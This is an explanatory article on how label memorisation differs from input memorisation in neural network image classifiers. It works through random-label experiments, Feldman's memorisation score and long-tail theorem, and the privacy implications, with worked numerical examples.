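# Label memorisation and input memorisation in neural networks, and why the second is harder to show

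## Two meanings of memorisation

In machine learning, memorisation means that a trained model holds information particular to individual training examples, beyond the patterns those examples share. For neural networks, the word has two meanings. In label memorisation, the network can reproduce the label that came with a training example, such as "frog" for a certain photograph. In input memorisation, the network's parameters contain enough information to recover the photograph itself. Label memorisation is fairly easy to check and input memorisation is much harder to show, but researchers often call both "memorisation".

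### Training a network

A neural network is a function with a large number, $p$, of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Its input is a list of $d$ values, such as the pixel brightnesses of a photograph. The network combines these values with the weights through several layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step between layers. Training uses $n$ examples, each of which pairs an input $x$ with a label $y$, the answer the network should give. The network's output might be a probability for each possible label.

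To train the network is to look for weights that make its answers on the training set as good as possible. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the ways researchers define memorisation, describe the goal as finding the weights that make one sum, with a term for each training example, as small as possible:

$$L(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + L(f_\theta(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(f_\theta(x_n), y_n)$$

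Here $\theta$ is the list of all $p$ weights, $f_\theta(x_1)$ is the network's output on the first input, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. Training usually reduces the sum by gradient descent, which computes how much a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times, usually on a small batch of examples at a time.

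Each training step uses the inputs as well as the labels. In the first layer of a fully connected network, the change to a weight is proportional to the input value that weight multiplies, so each step adds scaled copies of some training inputs to the weights. After thousands of steps, many such copies have been added together, and it is not obvious whether anyone could separate them.

Training error is the share of training examples that the finished network labels wrongly. Test error is the same share for examples from the same source that the network did not train on, and it is the better guide to how the network will do in use. The two can differ a lot. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in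 ten classes. In the plainest version of their set-up, the training error was zero and the test error was 14.25%.

That network had about 33 weights for every training image. Researchers call such a model overparameterised, meaning that it has many more tunable parameters than data points (Feldman, 2019, *Does Learning Require Memorization?*). With so many parameters, a network can fit even meaningless labels. When Zhang and colleagues replaced every label with a random one, the same network again reached zero training error, but its accuracy on the test images fell to 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. Ten years later, Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, still start from the premise that modern networks are heavily overparameterised and can fit arbitrary labels.

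Overparameterised here means that the network has many more weights than training examples. It still has far fewer weights than the training set has pixel values. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the 50,000 training images have 153.6 million, or about 93 for every weight.

### One hundred photographs

The gap is easier to see in a smaller case. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes to tell frogs from trucks, using $n = 100$ images from CIFAR-10, 50 of each. Each image has $32 \times 32$ pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, so $d = 3{,}072$. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a file format that stores each image as one byte for the label followed by 3,072 bytes for the pixel values.

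How much would a network have to hold to know all the labels? With two classes, one yes-or-no answer settles each photograph, so the labels take 100 bits. (Somebody who already knew that the classes were equal in size could manage with about 96.) The measure in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives the same figure as a ceiling. For $V$ possible labels, it credits the model on each example with

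$$\log_2 V + \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits, where $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. A model that guesses evenly between frog and truck scores zero. One that puts 90% on the right label every time scores about 85 bits over the 100 photographs, and one that is certain and right every time scores 100.

Each photograph takes $3{,}072 \times 8 = 24{,}576$ bits, so all 100 take 2,457,600 bits, or about 300 kilobytes, while their labels would fit in thirteen typed characters. This raw count overstates the information in the images, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and a good compression program would shrink the files. A blurred copy may also be enough for a person to recognise the picture. Even so, the gap between 100 bits and a couple of million is so large that evidence that a network has stored the labels is very weak evidence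 that it has stored the images.

Label fitting, which many authors call interpolation, means giving the recorded label on every training example. It is a weaker condition than label memorisation. In Feldman's informal definition, a training method memorises an example's label if the model gives that label after training on the full set but probably would not if that example were left out. Suppose one of the 50 frogs is a typical frog, green and squat, in the middle of the frame. A network trained on the other 99 photographs would very likely call it a frog anyway, so the network trained on all 100 has fitted its label without memorising it. Now suppose one of the trucks is green and half hidden in long grass. A network trained on the other 99 photographs would probably call it a frog. If the network trained on all 100 calls it a truck, it does so because that photograph was in the training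 set with that label. Feldman's memorisation score measures how much including an example in the training set raises the probability that the model gives its label.

So a network with zero training error on the 100 photographs may have memorised most of their labels or only a handful. The bit count above does not distinguish these cases, because a network that had only learned what frogs look like would also score 100.

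Input memorisation means that the weights hold enough information to recover a training input exactly or almost exactly. Here, an input is the 3,072 pixel values of one photograph. The definition does not depend on the label or on whether the network predicts it correctly.

Either kind of storage can occur without the other. For example, a simple classifier with one weight for each pixel value adds up the weighted values and outputs "frog" if the sum is positive and "truck" if it is negative. To fit the labels of 100 photographs, its 3,072 weights must satisfy 100 equations. If no photograph is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have an exact solution for any labels, so the classifier can memorise even labels chosen by coin toss. But 3,072 weights of 32 bits each hold 98,304 bits, which is 4% of the raw size of the photographs. They might have room for one or a few photographs,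 but not for all 100 in full detail.

A model can also memorise inputs without memorising all their labels. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, point to the nearest-neighbour classifier, an old method whose "model" is just a description of the dataset. It labels a new photograph by a vote among the most similar stored ones. With five voters it can mislabel a training photograph, because the nearest neighbours of a half-hidden truck may be the truck photograph itself and four frogs. Input memorisation is clear here because the classifier stores every training input by design. A neural network's weights are a long list of numbers, and inspecting them doesn't readily show whether they contain any training photographs.

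### One word for both

Iurada and colleagues write that the number of parameters a network needs to memorise its training data depends on what one means by memorisation. Brown and colleagues note that the word commonly refers to label memorisation, but they study a different kind, and prove that for some tasks any accurate model must encode nearly all the information about many whole examples. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), who reconstruct training images from classifiers in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, find no consensus on the term. They say that theorists usually mean memorisation of labels, and that memorisation of inputs is harder to show because one has to reconstruct samples from the model.

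Even people who distinguish the two meanings can confuse them. Buzaglo and colleagues list Brown and colleagues' paper among works on label memorisation, although that paper expressly contrasts its results with label memorisation. The US standards agency does something similar in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST (2025) explains that attackers can reconstruct training samples partly because neural networks tend to memorise their training data. The first two works it then cites are Zhang and colleagues on random labels and Feldman on the need to memorise labels. Both are about labels, and the small classifier above shows that a model can fit any labels without having room for the inputs.

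Writers on language models mostly use "memorisation" in the input sense. In *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a model memorises when it can reproduce specific training sequences given a suitable context. The two meanings overlap in language models because the model learns to predict the next word of a text, so each word is the label for one prediction and part of the input for the next. A model that gives the recorded next word at every step therefore reproduces the training text. In a frog-or-truck classifier, the labels are not part of the input, so the two claims are easier to separate.

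Other definitions measure information directly. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, measure how much a model reveals about its particular training set to someone who already knows the source the data came from. Their measure includes what the model holds about these 50 frogs, even if no one has a practical way to read it out, but excludes what the model has learned about frogs in general.

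That last condition is a large part of why input memorisation is hard to show. Checking label fitting requires running the network on its 100 training photographs and comparing its answers with the record. Checking label memorisation also requires training again without the example, which takes computing time but is straightforward. Checking input memorisation is harder because a classifier never outputs a photograph. Someone has to produce one from the weights, then show that it came from the weights and was not a lucky guess at what a frog picture looks like.

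A failed attempt to extract training examples from a network is only weak evidence that the network has not memorised them. Usynin and colleagues separate memorisation, the information a model stores about individual examples, from leakage, the information it reproduces when someone queries it. A network could store a lot of information and leak almost none of it to the methods people have tried. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems concern how much a model must store, and leave open whether an attacker with limited computing power could extract it.

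### What each kind discloses

The difference matters a great deal for privacy. Suppose a company publishes the frog-and-truck classifier, and a stranger runs one of the training photographs through it and gets the answer "truck". The stranger learns nothing new from the memorised label, because they already had the photograph and could see the truck in it. If they could recover a photograph they had never had, they would learn something new, and if it were a portrait or a medical scan, the person in it would have reason to object. The risk is clearer with text. Brown and colleagues mention earlier work in which models that predict the next word reproduced phone numbers and addresses from their training data, and Feldman and colleagues cite an attack that extracted personal addresses from the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

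Memorised labels can still cause harm. If the inputs are patients' scans and the labels are diagnoses, anyone who holds a patient's scan may be able to recover the recorded diagnosis from the model. Memorisation can also help an attacker with membership inference, which means deciding whether an input they hold was in the training set. Usynin and colleagues report growing evidence that heavily memorised examples are more exposed to it. NIST gives the example of a medical study of people with a rare disease, where learning that someone took part is itself a disclosure. In these cases, though, the attacker already has the input.

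Differential privacy is a safeguard against both kinds of memorisation. It guarantees that a training procedure would produce any given model with nearly the same probability if any single example were removed from the training set. The two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stronger guarantee.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.1. In NIST's *Differential Privacy for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis*, Joseph Near and two co-authors explain that someone who looks at the output cannot tell whether the analysis used a particular person's data, or what that data contained. The guarantee covers an example's input and label together. It limits how much training on the picture of the half-hidden truck can change the network's answer for that picture, and how much of the picture can end up in the weights. However, a network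 trained without the guarantee has not necessarily memorised anything.

The claim that a network "memorised its training data" could mean that it stored the labels, which may amount to 100 bits, or the inputs, which may amount to about two million. These two claims need different evidence.

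## How label memorisation is shown

### The random-label test

One way to show that a network can memorise labels is to train it on labels that it can only get right by memorising them. A tester replaces every label in an ordinary dataset with a random one from the same list of classes, so one frog might be labelled "ship" and the next "truck". The tester keeps these new labels fixed, trains the network with the usual settings, and then counts its errors on the training images.

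If the network gets few of the random labels wrong, it has memorised them. A picture's random label can't be predicted from the picture or from the other labels, because each label is drawn separately. The network can only have learned it from that picture's own entry in the training set. Luck is easy to rule out, because guessing among ten classes gets only about one label in ten right.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test in 2016. Besides the CIFAR-10 run that reached zero training error, they tried ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. Guessing would get about 1,300 of the random labels right, but their network got 95.2% of them, or about 1.22 million. They then added dropout, which disables a random part of the network at each training step, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Both are standard ways to limit this kind of fitting, but the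 training error was still only about 9%. They had not tuned the settings for random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. Weight decay did stop AlexNet, an older design, from fitting random CIFAR-10 labels.

The result was a problem for statistical learning theory, which explains good test performance by the simplicity of the models a method can produce. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) gives the argument as philosophers and theorists now read it. If the networks were simple in this sense, their training error and test error would be similar. Random labels make the test error high, so the training error would be high too, but it is close to zero. The same networks do well on the test set when the labels are true, so this kind of simplicity cannot explain their good performance.

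The test measures whether a network can memorise labels, but not whether it does so when the labels make sense and there is something better to learn.

### Simple patterns come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues compared training on real data with training on noise. In one experiment, they trained a small network for one pass over the data from each of 100 different sets of starting weights, and recorded how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. With real data, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When they replaced the images with random pixels, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would produce. If the network stored examples one by one, they should all be about equally hard to learn, so on real data it was relying on something that the easy examples share.

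They also gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images and tracked accuracy on held-out images. That accuracy peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. *Memorization in deep learning*, a 2024 survey, also reports that networks learn patterns early in training and memorise mostly later. A plausible explanation it gives is that, early on, the weight changes from wrongly labelled examples point in inconsistent directions and largely cancel, while those from a few thousand correctly labelled frog images add up.

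Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout and similar techniques could reduce a network's ability to fit random labels without reducing its accuracy on real data, which suggests that good performance doesn't depend on memorising. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, object that even with these techniques the networks still memorised a significant fraction of the random labels and fitted the true training data almost perfectly. Their objection is reasonable, because a network that is worse at fitting 50,000 random labels may still have enough capacity to memorise the few thousand unusual photographs in a real dataset. Settling the question requires a measure that works on a single example with its real label.

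### The leave-one-out score

Feldman's memorisation score is such a measure. Let $S$ be the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example $i$, $A$ the training method and $h$ the network it produces. The score of example $i$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

These are probabilities because training involves chance. The starting weights are random, and the order of the examples usually is too, so two runs on the same data give different networks.

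Suppose a training set includes a photograph of a truck half hidden in long grass. Someone trains 100 networks on the full set and 95 of them call it a truck, then trains another 100 without that photograph and only 10 do. The score is the difference between these proportions, $0.95 - 0.10 = 0.85$. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when its score passes some fixed level such as 0.5, so this label would count as memorised.

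A network can predict the label of a typical green frog from the other frogs, so 99% of the networks trained with that picture might label it correctly, and 97% of those trained without it, which gives a score of 0.02. If the same frog were mislabelled as a truck, perhaps 95% of the networks trained with it would call it a truck, and 1% of the others, for a score of 0.94. A high score therefore doesn't distinguish a correct label on an unusual picture from a wrong label on an ordinary one.

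The score can also miss memorised examples. If the dataset contains two nearly identical photographs of the hidden truck, the network can still learn the label from one when the other is removed, so both get low scores even if the network has memorised the pair.

### The average score is the generalisation gap

Anyone who averages the score over all $n$ training examples gets a familiar quantity. The first terms average to the network's training accuracy. In the second term, the network has trained on the other $n-1$ examples and gets $x_i$ for the first time. Since $x_i$ came from the same source as the rest, it is as good as a test example. Averaged over all the training sets one might have collected, the second term is therefore the test accuracy of a network trained on $n-1$ examples:

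$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)\right] = \mathbb{E}[\text{training accuracy}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{test accuracy with } n-1 \text{ examples}].$$

One example more or less hardly matters in a large dataset, so the right-hand side is in practice the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. (Feldman states this in terms of errors, and the printed lemma has the two error terms in the wrong order, which flips the sign.)

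Two numbers that most papers already report therefore give an estimate of the average memorisation score. The table applies the formula to single runs by Zhang and colleagues, all with Inception-family networks.

| Training run | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, true labels, with dropout, weight decay and altered copies of the images | 92.18% | 77.84% | 0.14 |
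| ImageNet, true labels, without any of these | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.40 |

The two ImageNet runs used the same photographs and the same network design, so the amount of label memorisation depends on the training recipe as well as on the data. An average doesn't show which labels the network memorised. An average of 0.14 could mean that one image in seven scored 1 and the rest scored 0, or that nearly every image had a small score.

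Scoring individual examples takes far more computation. Estimating each probability to within about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs, so scoring 50,000 examples separately would take about five million. Feldman and Zhang needed only a few thousand because they left out a random 30% of the data in each run. Researchers often use a quicker substitute. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses an example's average loss over training, which is higher for examples that are hard to learn because their loss stays high for longer. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of why vision networks do badly on scientific images, tests only the hardest 5% of each training set and assumes the other 95% make no difference to the comparison. That is a bold assumption, given Feldman and Zhang's estimate that about 32% of ImageNet examples score 0.3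 or more.

### Random labels as a probe

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, used random labels without disrupting the network's ordinary training. Each ImageNet photograph kept its true label and got a second, random label out of 100,000 possible ones. The network trained on the true labels. Beside its normal output layer, they attached an extra one called a random label prediction head. Its input is the network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The head's errors changed only the head's own weights, so the rest of the network never trained on the random labels.

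By the end of training, the head on the last layer of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, gave the right random label for about 70% of the training images. Guessing would be right once in 100,000 tries. A head attached after the first layer got almost none right, and accuracy rose with depth. To check whether the head was memorising the labels by itself, Becker and colleagues trained the same head on a network that still had its random starting weights, and it failed. The exact figure still depends on the head, because a wide enough head with an extra layer could recover many more labels.

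So by the last layer the activations for a training photograph are distinctive enough to tell it apart from most of the others, although the task only requires its class. This is different from label memorisation in Feldman's sense. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, Becker and colleagues compared the head's accuracy on each image with the image's memorisation score and found a correlation of only 0.08. The head's accuracy on an image was stable across repeated estimates, so noise does not explain the low correlation. The two methods measure different things, so a result from one is poor evidence about the other. The head's success does not show input memorisation either, because the head works on activations that the network computes from the photograph, which the tester has to supply.

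The heads can also suppress memorisation when the network is trained to make the random labels hard to predict. This raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. On a version of ImageNet with very few images for some classes, the network could no longer learn classes with fewer than 80 training images.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested more directly whether a network memorises in its last layers, as the rise in accuracy with depth might suggest. They trained a network to fit a set of images, 10% of which had wrong labels that it had to memorise. Then they reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained that layer alone, using only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the wrong labels, so those labels did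 not depend on what that layer had learned from the mislabelled images. They depended instead on a few units, often around five for each example, scattered over many layers. The two studies are compatible, because the activations at the last layer depend on all the layers before it.

### Same labels, different networks

If two networks memorise the same random labels, have they learned the same thing? Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with one fixed set of random labels. The networks had the same design and differed only in their starting weights. To measure disagreement on an image, they used

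$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{m=1}^{20} H(p_m),$$

where $p_m$ is the list of probabilities that network $m$ gives to the ten classes, $\bar p$ is the average of the 20 lists, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a list is spread. The result is zero when all 20 networks give the same probabilities and large when each is confident of a different class.

The networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they disagreed more and more as training went on, while each one grew more confident. The class a network gave an unseen frog depended on its starting weights, and all ten classes were equally likely. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed much less. Gu and Tresp (2019) had reached a similar result by another method in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*. They generated the images to which one network responded most strongly and gave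 them to a second network. Networks trained on true labels responded alike even when their designs differed, but networks trained on random labels did not, even when only their starting weights differed.

This rules out the simple view that every network memorises by giving a new image the label of the most similar training image, under the same measure of similarity. It also limits what can be learned from a perfect score on random labels, because that score fixes the network's answers on the 50,000 training images and leaves them nearly arbitrary elsewhere.

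Networks do not memorise random labels entirely independently of one another. Attri and Guth counted how many passes over the data a network needed to reach 95% training accuracy. Their fitted curve for random labels gives about 59 passes with 3,125 images and about 36 with 50,000, so the network needed to see each image fewer times when it had more randomly labelled images to memorise. They don't know why. Each point on the curve comes from one run, and with random-pixel images the effect disappeared at the larger dataset sizes if batch size and learning rate grew with the dataset.

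### Why this evidence is cheap

The 300 training runs that Attri and Guth report took about 15.4 hours on a single graphics processor. Experiments like theirs need little computing time partly because the networks are small, but mainly because the tester already holds every input and only has to compare a class name with the one on record. None of these tests requires recovering a photograph from the network. Scoring every example in a large dataset can take thousands of runs, but it is clear what would count as a result. The tester also knows the odds of a lucky guess before starting, because the list of possible answers is short.

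## Why long-tailed data reward label memorisation

Image classifiers memorise many labels even when the data are ordinary and the labels are correct. The most accurate networks usually fit almost every training label, including the odd ones. According to textbook statistics, this should make their predictions worse, because a label that nothing else in the training set supports is probably noise. In a paper posted in 2019 and published in 2020, Feldman proposed that memorisation helps because real data contain many rare kinds of example, and a network that does not memorise one-off examples will get too many of those kinds wrong.

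### The problem of a single example

Photographs of trucks come in different kinds, such as a truck side-on in a car park, head-on on a motorway, or half hidden in long grass. A few kinds are common and most are rare. A distribution has a long tail when its many rare kinds together make up a large share of the data. Feldman calls these kinds subpopulations and notes that they need not match any category a person would name.

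In a training set of $n$ photographs, a kind of photograph that makes up $1/n$ of all photographs appears once on average. A training example that is the only one of its kind is called a singleton. How much memorising a singleton's label helps on test data depends on how common its kind is outside the training set. Suppose $n$ is 50,000 and one photograph in 50,000 shows a truck in long grass. A network that memorises the label "truck" for its single example should get about one more test photograph in 50,000 right. If the singleton is something that will never recur, such as an accidental double exposure, memorising its label does not improve test accuracy.

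If a training set contains one photograph of a rare type of truck and one outlier, a learner can't tell from the counts which type will appear again. Memorising the outlier's label does almost no harm, since hardly any future photographs will be of its type, while ignoring the truck lowers accuracy by $1/n$. The best policy is therefore to memorise both.

One of Feldman's examples, again with $n = 50{,}000$, illustrates the trade-off. Half of all photographs come from 25,000 useful kinds, each with frequency one in 50,000. The other half come from 1.25 billion freak kinds, each with frequency one in 2.5 billion. A typical training set then has about 25,000 freak singletons and about 9,200 useful ones. Somebody who knew the frequencies could memorise only the useful ones and lose at most $1/n$ in accuracy. For somebody who doesn't know them, a singleton has about a 27% chance of being useful,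 so its expected frequency is about $0.27/n$. A method that mislabels 25,000 singletons, half the training set, is therefore more than 13 percentage points less accurate than the best possible method.

### The theorem

In the general version, there are $N$ kinds. Each kind gets a frequency drawn at random from a fixed list, and the frequencies are rescaled to add up to one. A separate random draw fixes the label of each kind. In the simplest case, all examples of a kind are identical and every recorded label is correct. The training method may be given the list of frequencies, but not which frequency each kind has.

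Let $\text{opt}$ be the lowest expected test error that any method can reach under these rules. It is usually well above zero, because some kinds never appear in the training set. Feldman proves that every training method has expected test error

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons not fitted}].$$

A singleton is "not fitted" if the trained model gives it a label other than the recorded one. (The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on.) The factor $\tau_1$ is

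$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind.

This fraction is the expected frequency of a kind that has turned up exactly once. A kind of frequency $\alpha$ turns up exactly once in $n$ examples with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, because one of the $n$ examples must be of that kind and the other $n-1$ must not. By Bayes' rule, a single appearance multiplies the prior weight of each possible value of $\alpha$ by this probability. Averaging $\alpha$ with the new weights gives $\tau_1$, and the factor $n$ cancels.

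In the proof, the expected test error is a sum over kinds. Each kind contributes its expected frequency, given the training set, times the probability that the trained model mislabels it. Multiplying the two is valid because frequencies and labels are drawn separately, so a kind's label carries no information about how common the kind is. Each singleton that the model gets wrong therefore adds $\tau_1$ to the error. For kinds that never appeared, the best any method can do is guess the most probable label given the rest of the data. The best method fits every training label and makes that guess everywhere else, and any other method's expected error is higher by at least $\tau_1$ for each singleton it leaves unfitted.

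### A worked case with 50,000 kinds

Feldman's main numerical example uses Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Let there be 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples. The most common kind makes up nearly 9% of the data. The kind ranked about 4,400th has an expected count of one, and the rarest an expected count of 0.09. Working through the formula gives roughly these numbers:

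| Appearances in the training set | Number of kinds | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,300 | 17% |
| One | 8,500 | 8% |
| Two or more | 4,200 | 75% |

The 8,500 singletons are 17% of the training set. For this distribution $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest kind. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a method memorises no singletons, so that it has to guess their labels. A guess is right one time in ten, so the method gets 90% of the singletons wrong. Its extra error is

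$$0.17 \times 0.47 \times 0.9 \approx 0.07,$$

or about 7 percentage points, which agrees with the figure that Feldman reports. The best possible method gets about 15% of test examples wrong, because it has to guess on the 17% that belong to kinds it never met. Refusing to memorise therefore raises the error from about 15% to about 22%.

### What the argument needs

The tail has to be heavy at frequencies near $1/n$, and many singletons are not enough. Feldman shows that $\tau_1$ is at least $1/(5n)$ times the share of the data that comes from kinds with frequencies between $1/(3n)$ and $2/n$. If every kind has a frequency far above or far below $1/n$, then $\tau_1$ is negligible. Half of a dataset could then be singletons from extremely rare kinds, and a network would lose almost no accuracy by ignoring them.

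The theorem is also about fitting labels, and fitting a label requires memorisation only if the network can't predict it from the other examples. A clearly visible truck of a rare kind may not need to be memorised, because the network can recognise it from other trucks. Other labels are hard to predict, either because they follow no pattern or because the pattern is too hard for the training method to find.

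This also explains why older theory led to the opposite conclusion. A standard bound on test error has to hold for any frequencies, including those where every singleton is too rare to matter at test time. Memorising singletons then makes the model more complex without reducing test error, so a method based on the bound will not memorise them. Feldman's theorem instead compares methods by their average performance over the random frequencies, and on average some singletons are worth memorising.

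### Wrong labels and photographs that never repeat

Real labels are sometimes wrong. Suppose that, with probability $1-\kappa$, the labeller replaces the correct label with one picked at random from all the classes. The recorded label of a singleton is still the best guess, because its probability of being correct is higher than any other label's by $\kappa$. Feldman shows that this noise multiplies the expected error added by not fitting a singleton by $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.8$, the added error in the Zipf example falls from $0.47/n$ to about $0.38/n$, so the best method still memorises singleton labels, including those that happen to be wrong. If a photograph of a common frog is mislabelled, however, the method can learn the correct label from thousands of other frog photographs, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

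The simple set-up also treats all examples of a kind as identical, but two photographs of trucks in long grass never match pixel for pixel. If memorising a photograph's label changed the network's answer only on that photograph, it would not affect test error. Feldman therefore adds the assumption of coupling, which means that the model's answer on a training example must be close to its answer on new examples of the same kind. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how close, and the test error added by each unfitted singleton becomes $\lambda\tau_1$. At $\lambda = 1$, the network is as likely to recognise other trucks in long grass as it is to recognise the half-hidden truck in its training set.

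Coupling holds fully for a nearest-neighbour classifier if every photograph is closer to the others of its kind than to any photograph of another kind. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers when the kinds are nearly unrelated to one another, but the example given uses inputs with on the order of $n^2$ values. With 50,000 photographs, each would need about 2.5 billion values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Feldman argues for coupling in neural networks only by analogy with these simpler methods, so the case for it depends on experiments.

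### Measuring the benefit on real images

Feldman and Zhang ran those experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They had to estimate a memorisation score for every training example and its influence on every test example. Influence is how much including the training example in the training set raises the probability of a correct answer on the test example.

They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so they could use the same networks to score every example. To score an example, they compared the networks trained with it to the networks trained without it. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the other two datasets, so about 1,400 networks were trained with any given ImageNet photograph and about 600 without it. The error from using a finite number of networks is then at most about 0.025. Training still took a lot of computation,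 because each ImageNet network made 100 passes over the data and one pass took about half an hour on eight graphics processors.

The estimate differs slightly from the leave-one-out score. A photograph with a near-duplicate has a leave-one-out score close to zero, but its estimated score can reach about 0.3, because with random 70% subsets the duplicate is also missing from 30% of the runs that lack the photograph.

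About 32% of ImageNet's training photographs scored 0.3 or more, and about 36% of CIFAR-100's scored 0.25 or more. MNIST had very few memorised examples, which fits the theory, because the digits vary little and each has thousands of examples. Feldman and Zhang found that the photographs with scores near 1 were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

Next, they trained new networks without the memorised examples. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of photographs with high scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The high-scoring photographs therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, but a difference of 0.8 points is small for about 410,000 photographs. A small difference is partly to be expected, since the theory predicts that many memorised examples are useless. The test is also indirect,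 because removing a photograph removes everything the network might have learned from it, including patterns it shares with other photographs.

More specifically, the theory predicts that many test examples depend on a single memorised training example, the only one of their kind in the training set. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test examples from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test example.

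| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test examples in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test examples with only one such training example | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

When they removed the training examples in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000 training images, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test examples in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. That fall is large partly because they had picked the pairs for their strong influence. The stronger evidence is that accuracy on the rest of the test set hardly changed. The removed examples had helped the network classify similar images and little else, as the theory assumes.

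Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which Feldman and Zhang attribute to the way the datasets were collected. Memorising such a photograph helps more on the test set than it would on photographs from outside the dataset. More than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of these showed similar scenes from different sources.

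Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on text. Instead of retraining thousands of networks, they scored each example with a formula that approximates the effect of giving it slightly less weight. The formula also let them identify which words contributed most to an example's score. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, removing the 30% of training sentences with the highest scores lowered test accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. That is a difference of about 13 sentences in a test set of 1,821. Removing the highest-scoring examples also lowered accuracy more than random removal on their other two tasks. The memorised sentences often contained wording that suggested the opposite label. On average, 36% of the phrases in the most memorised negative reviews were positive, compared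 with 23% in all negative reviews.

### What happens when a network can't memorise

Arpit and colleagues found that some standard techniques made networks much worse at fitting random labels without reducing their accuracy on real ones, which seems to count against the theory. Feldman replies that the networks that kept their accuracy were still memorising labels. Almost all of the networks still fitted the true training labels, while their test accuracy was at most 78%, so the gap between training and test accuracy, and therefore the average memorisation score, was still about 0.2 or higher. Only two of the techniques, masking parts of the input and adding random noise to it, held training accuracy down to about 97%. With those two, test accuracy did rise and fall with the ability to fit random labels.

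Differential privacy is a cleaner test, because it limits label memorisation. If a singleton's label is equally likely to be any of ten classes, a method with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ gives the right label with probability at most about $0.1 \times e^{\varepsilon}$. This is 11% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, barely better than guessing, and about 60% at $\varepsilon = 1.8$. Feldman cites results from 2017 in which private training reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, while the same networks without privacy reached 99.2% and 92.8%. Better methods should narrow the gap, but according to the theorem part of it will remain wherever the data have a long tail.

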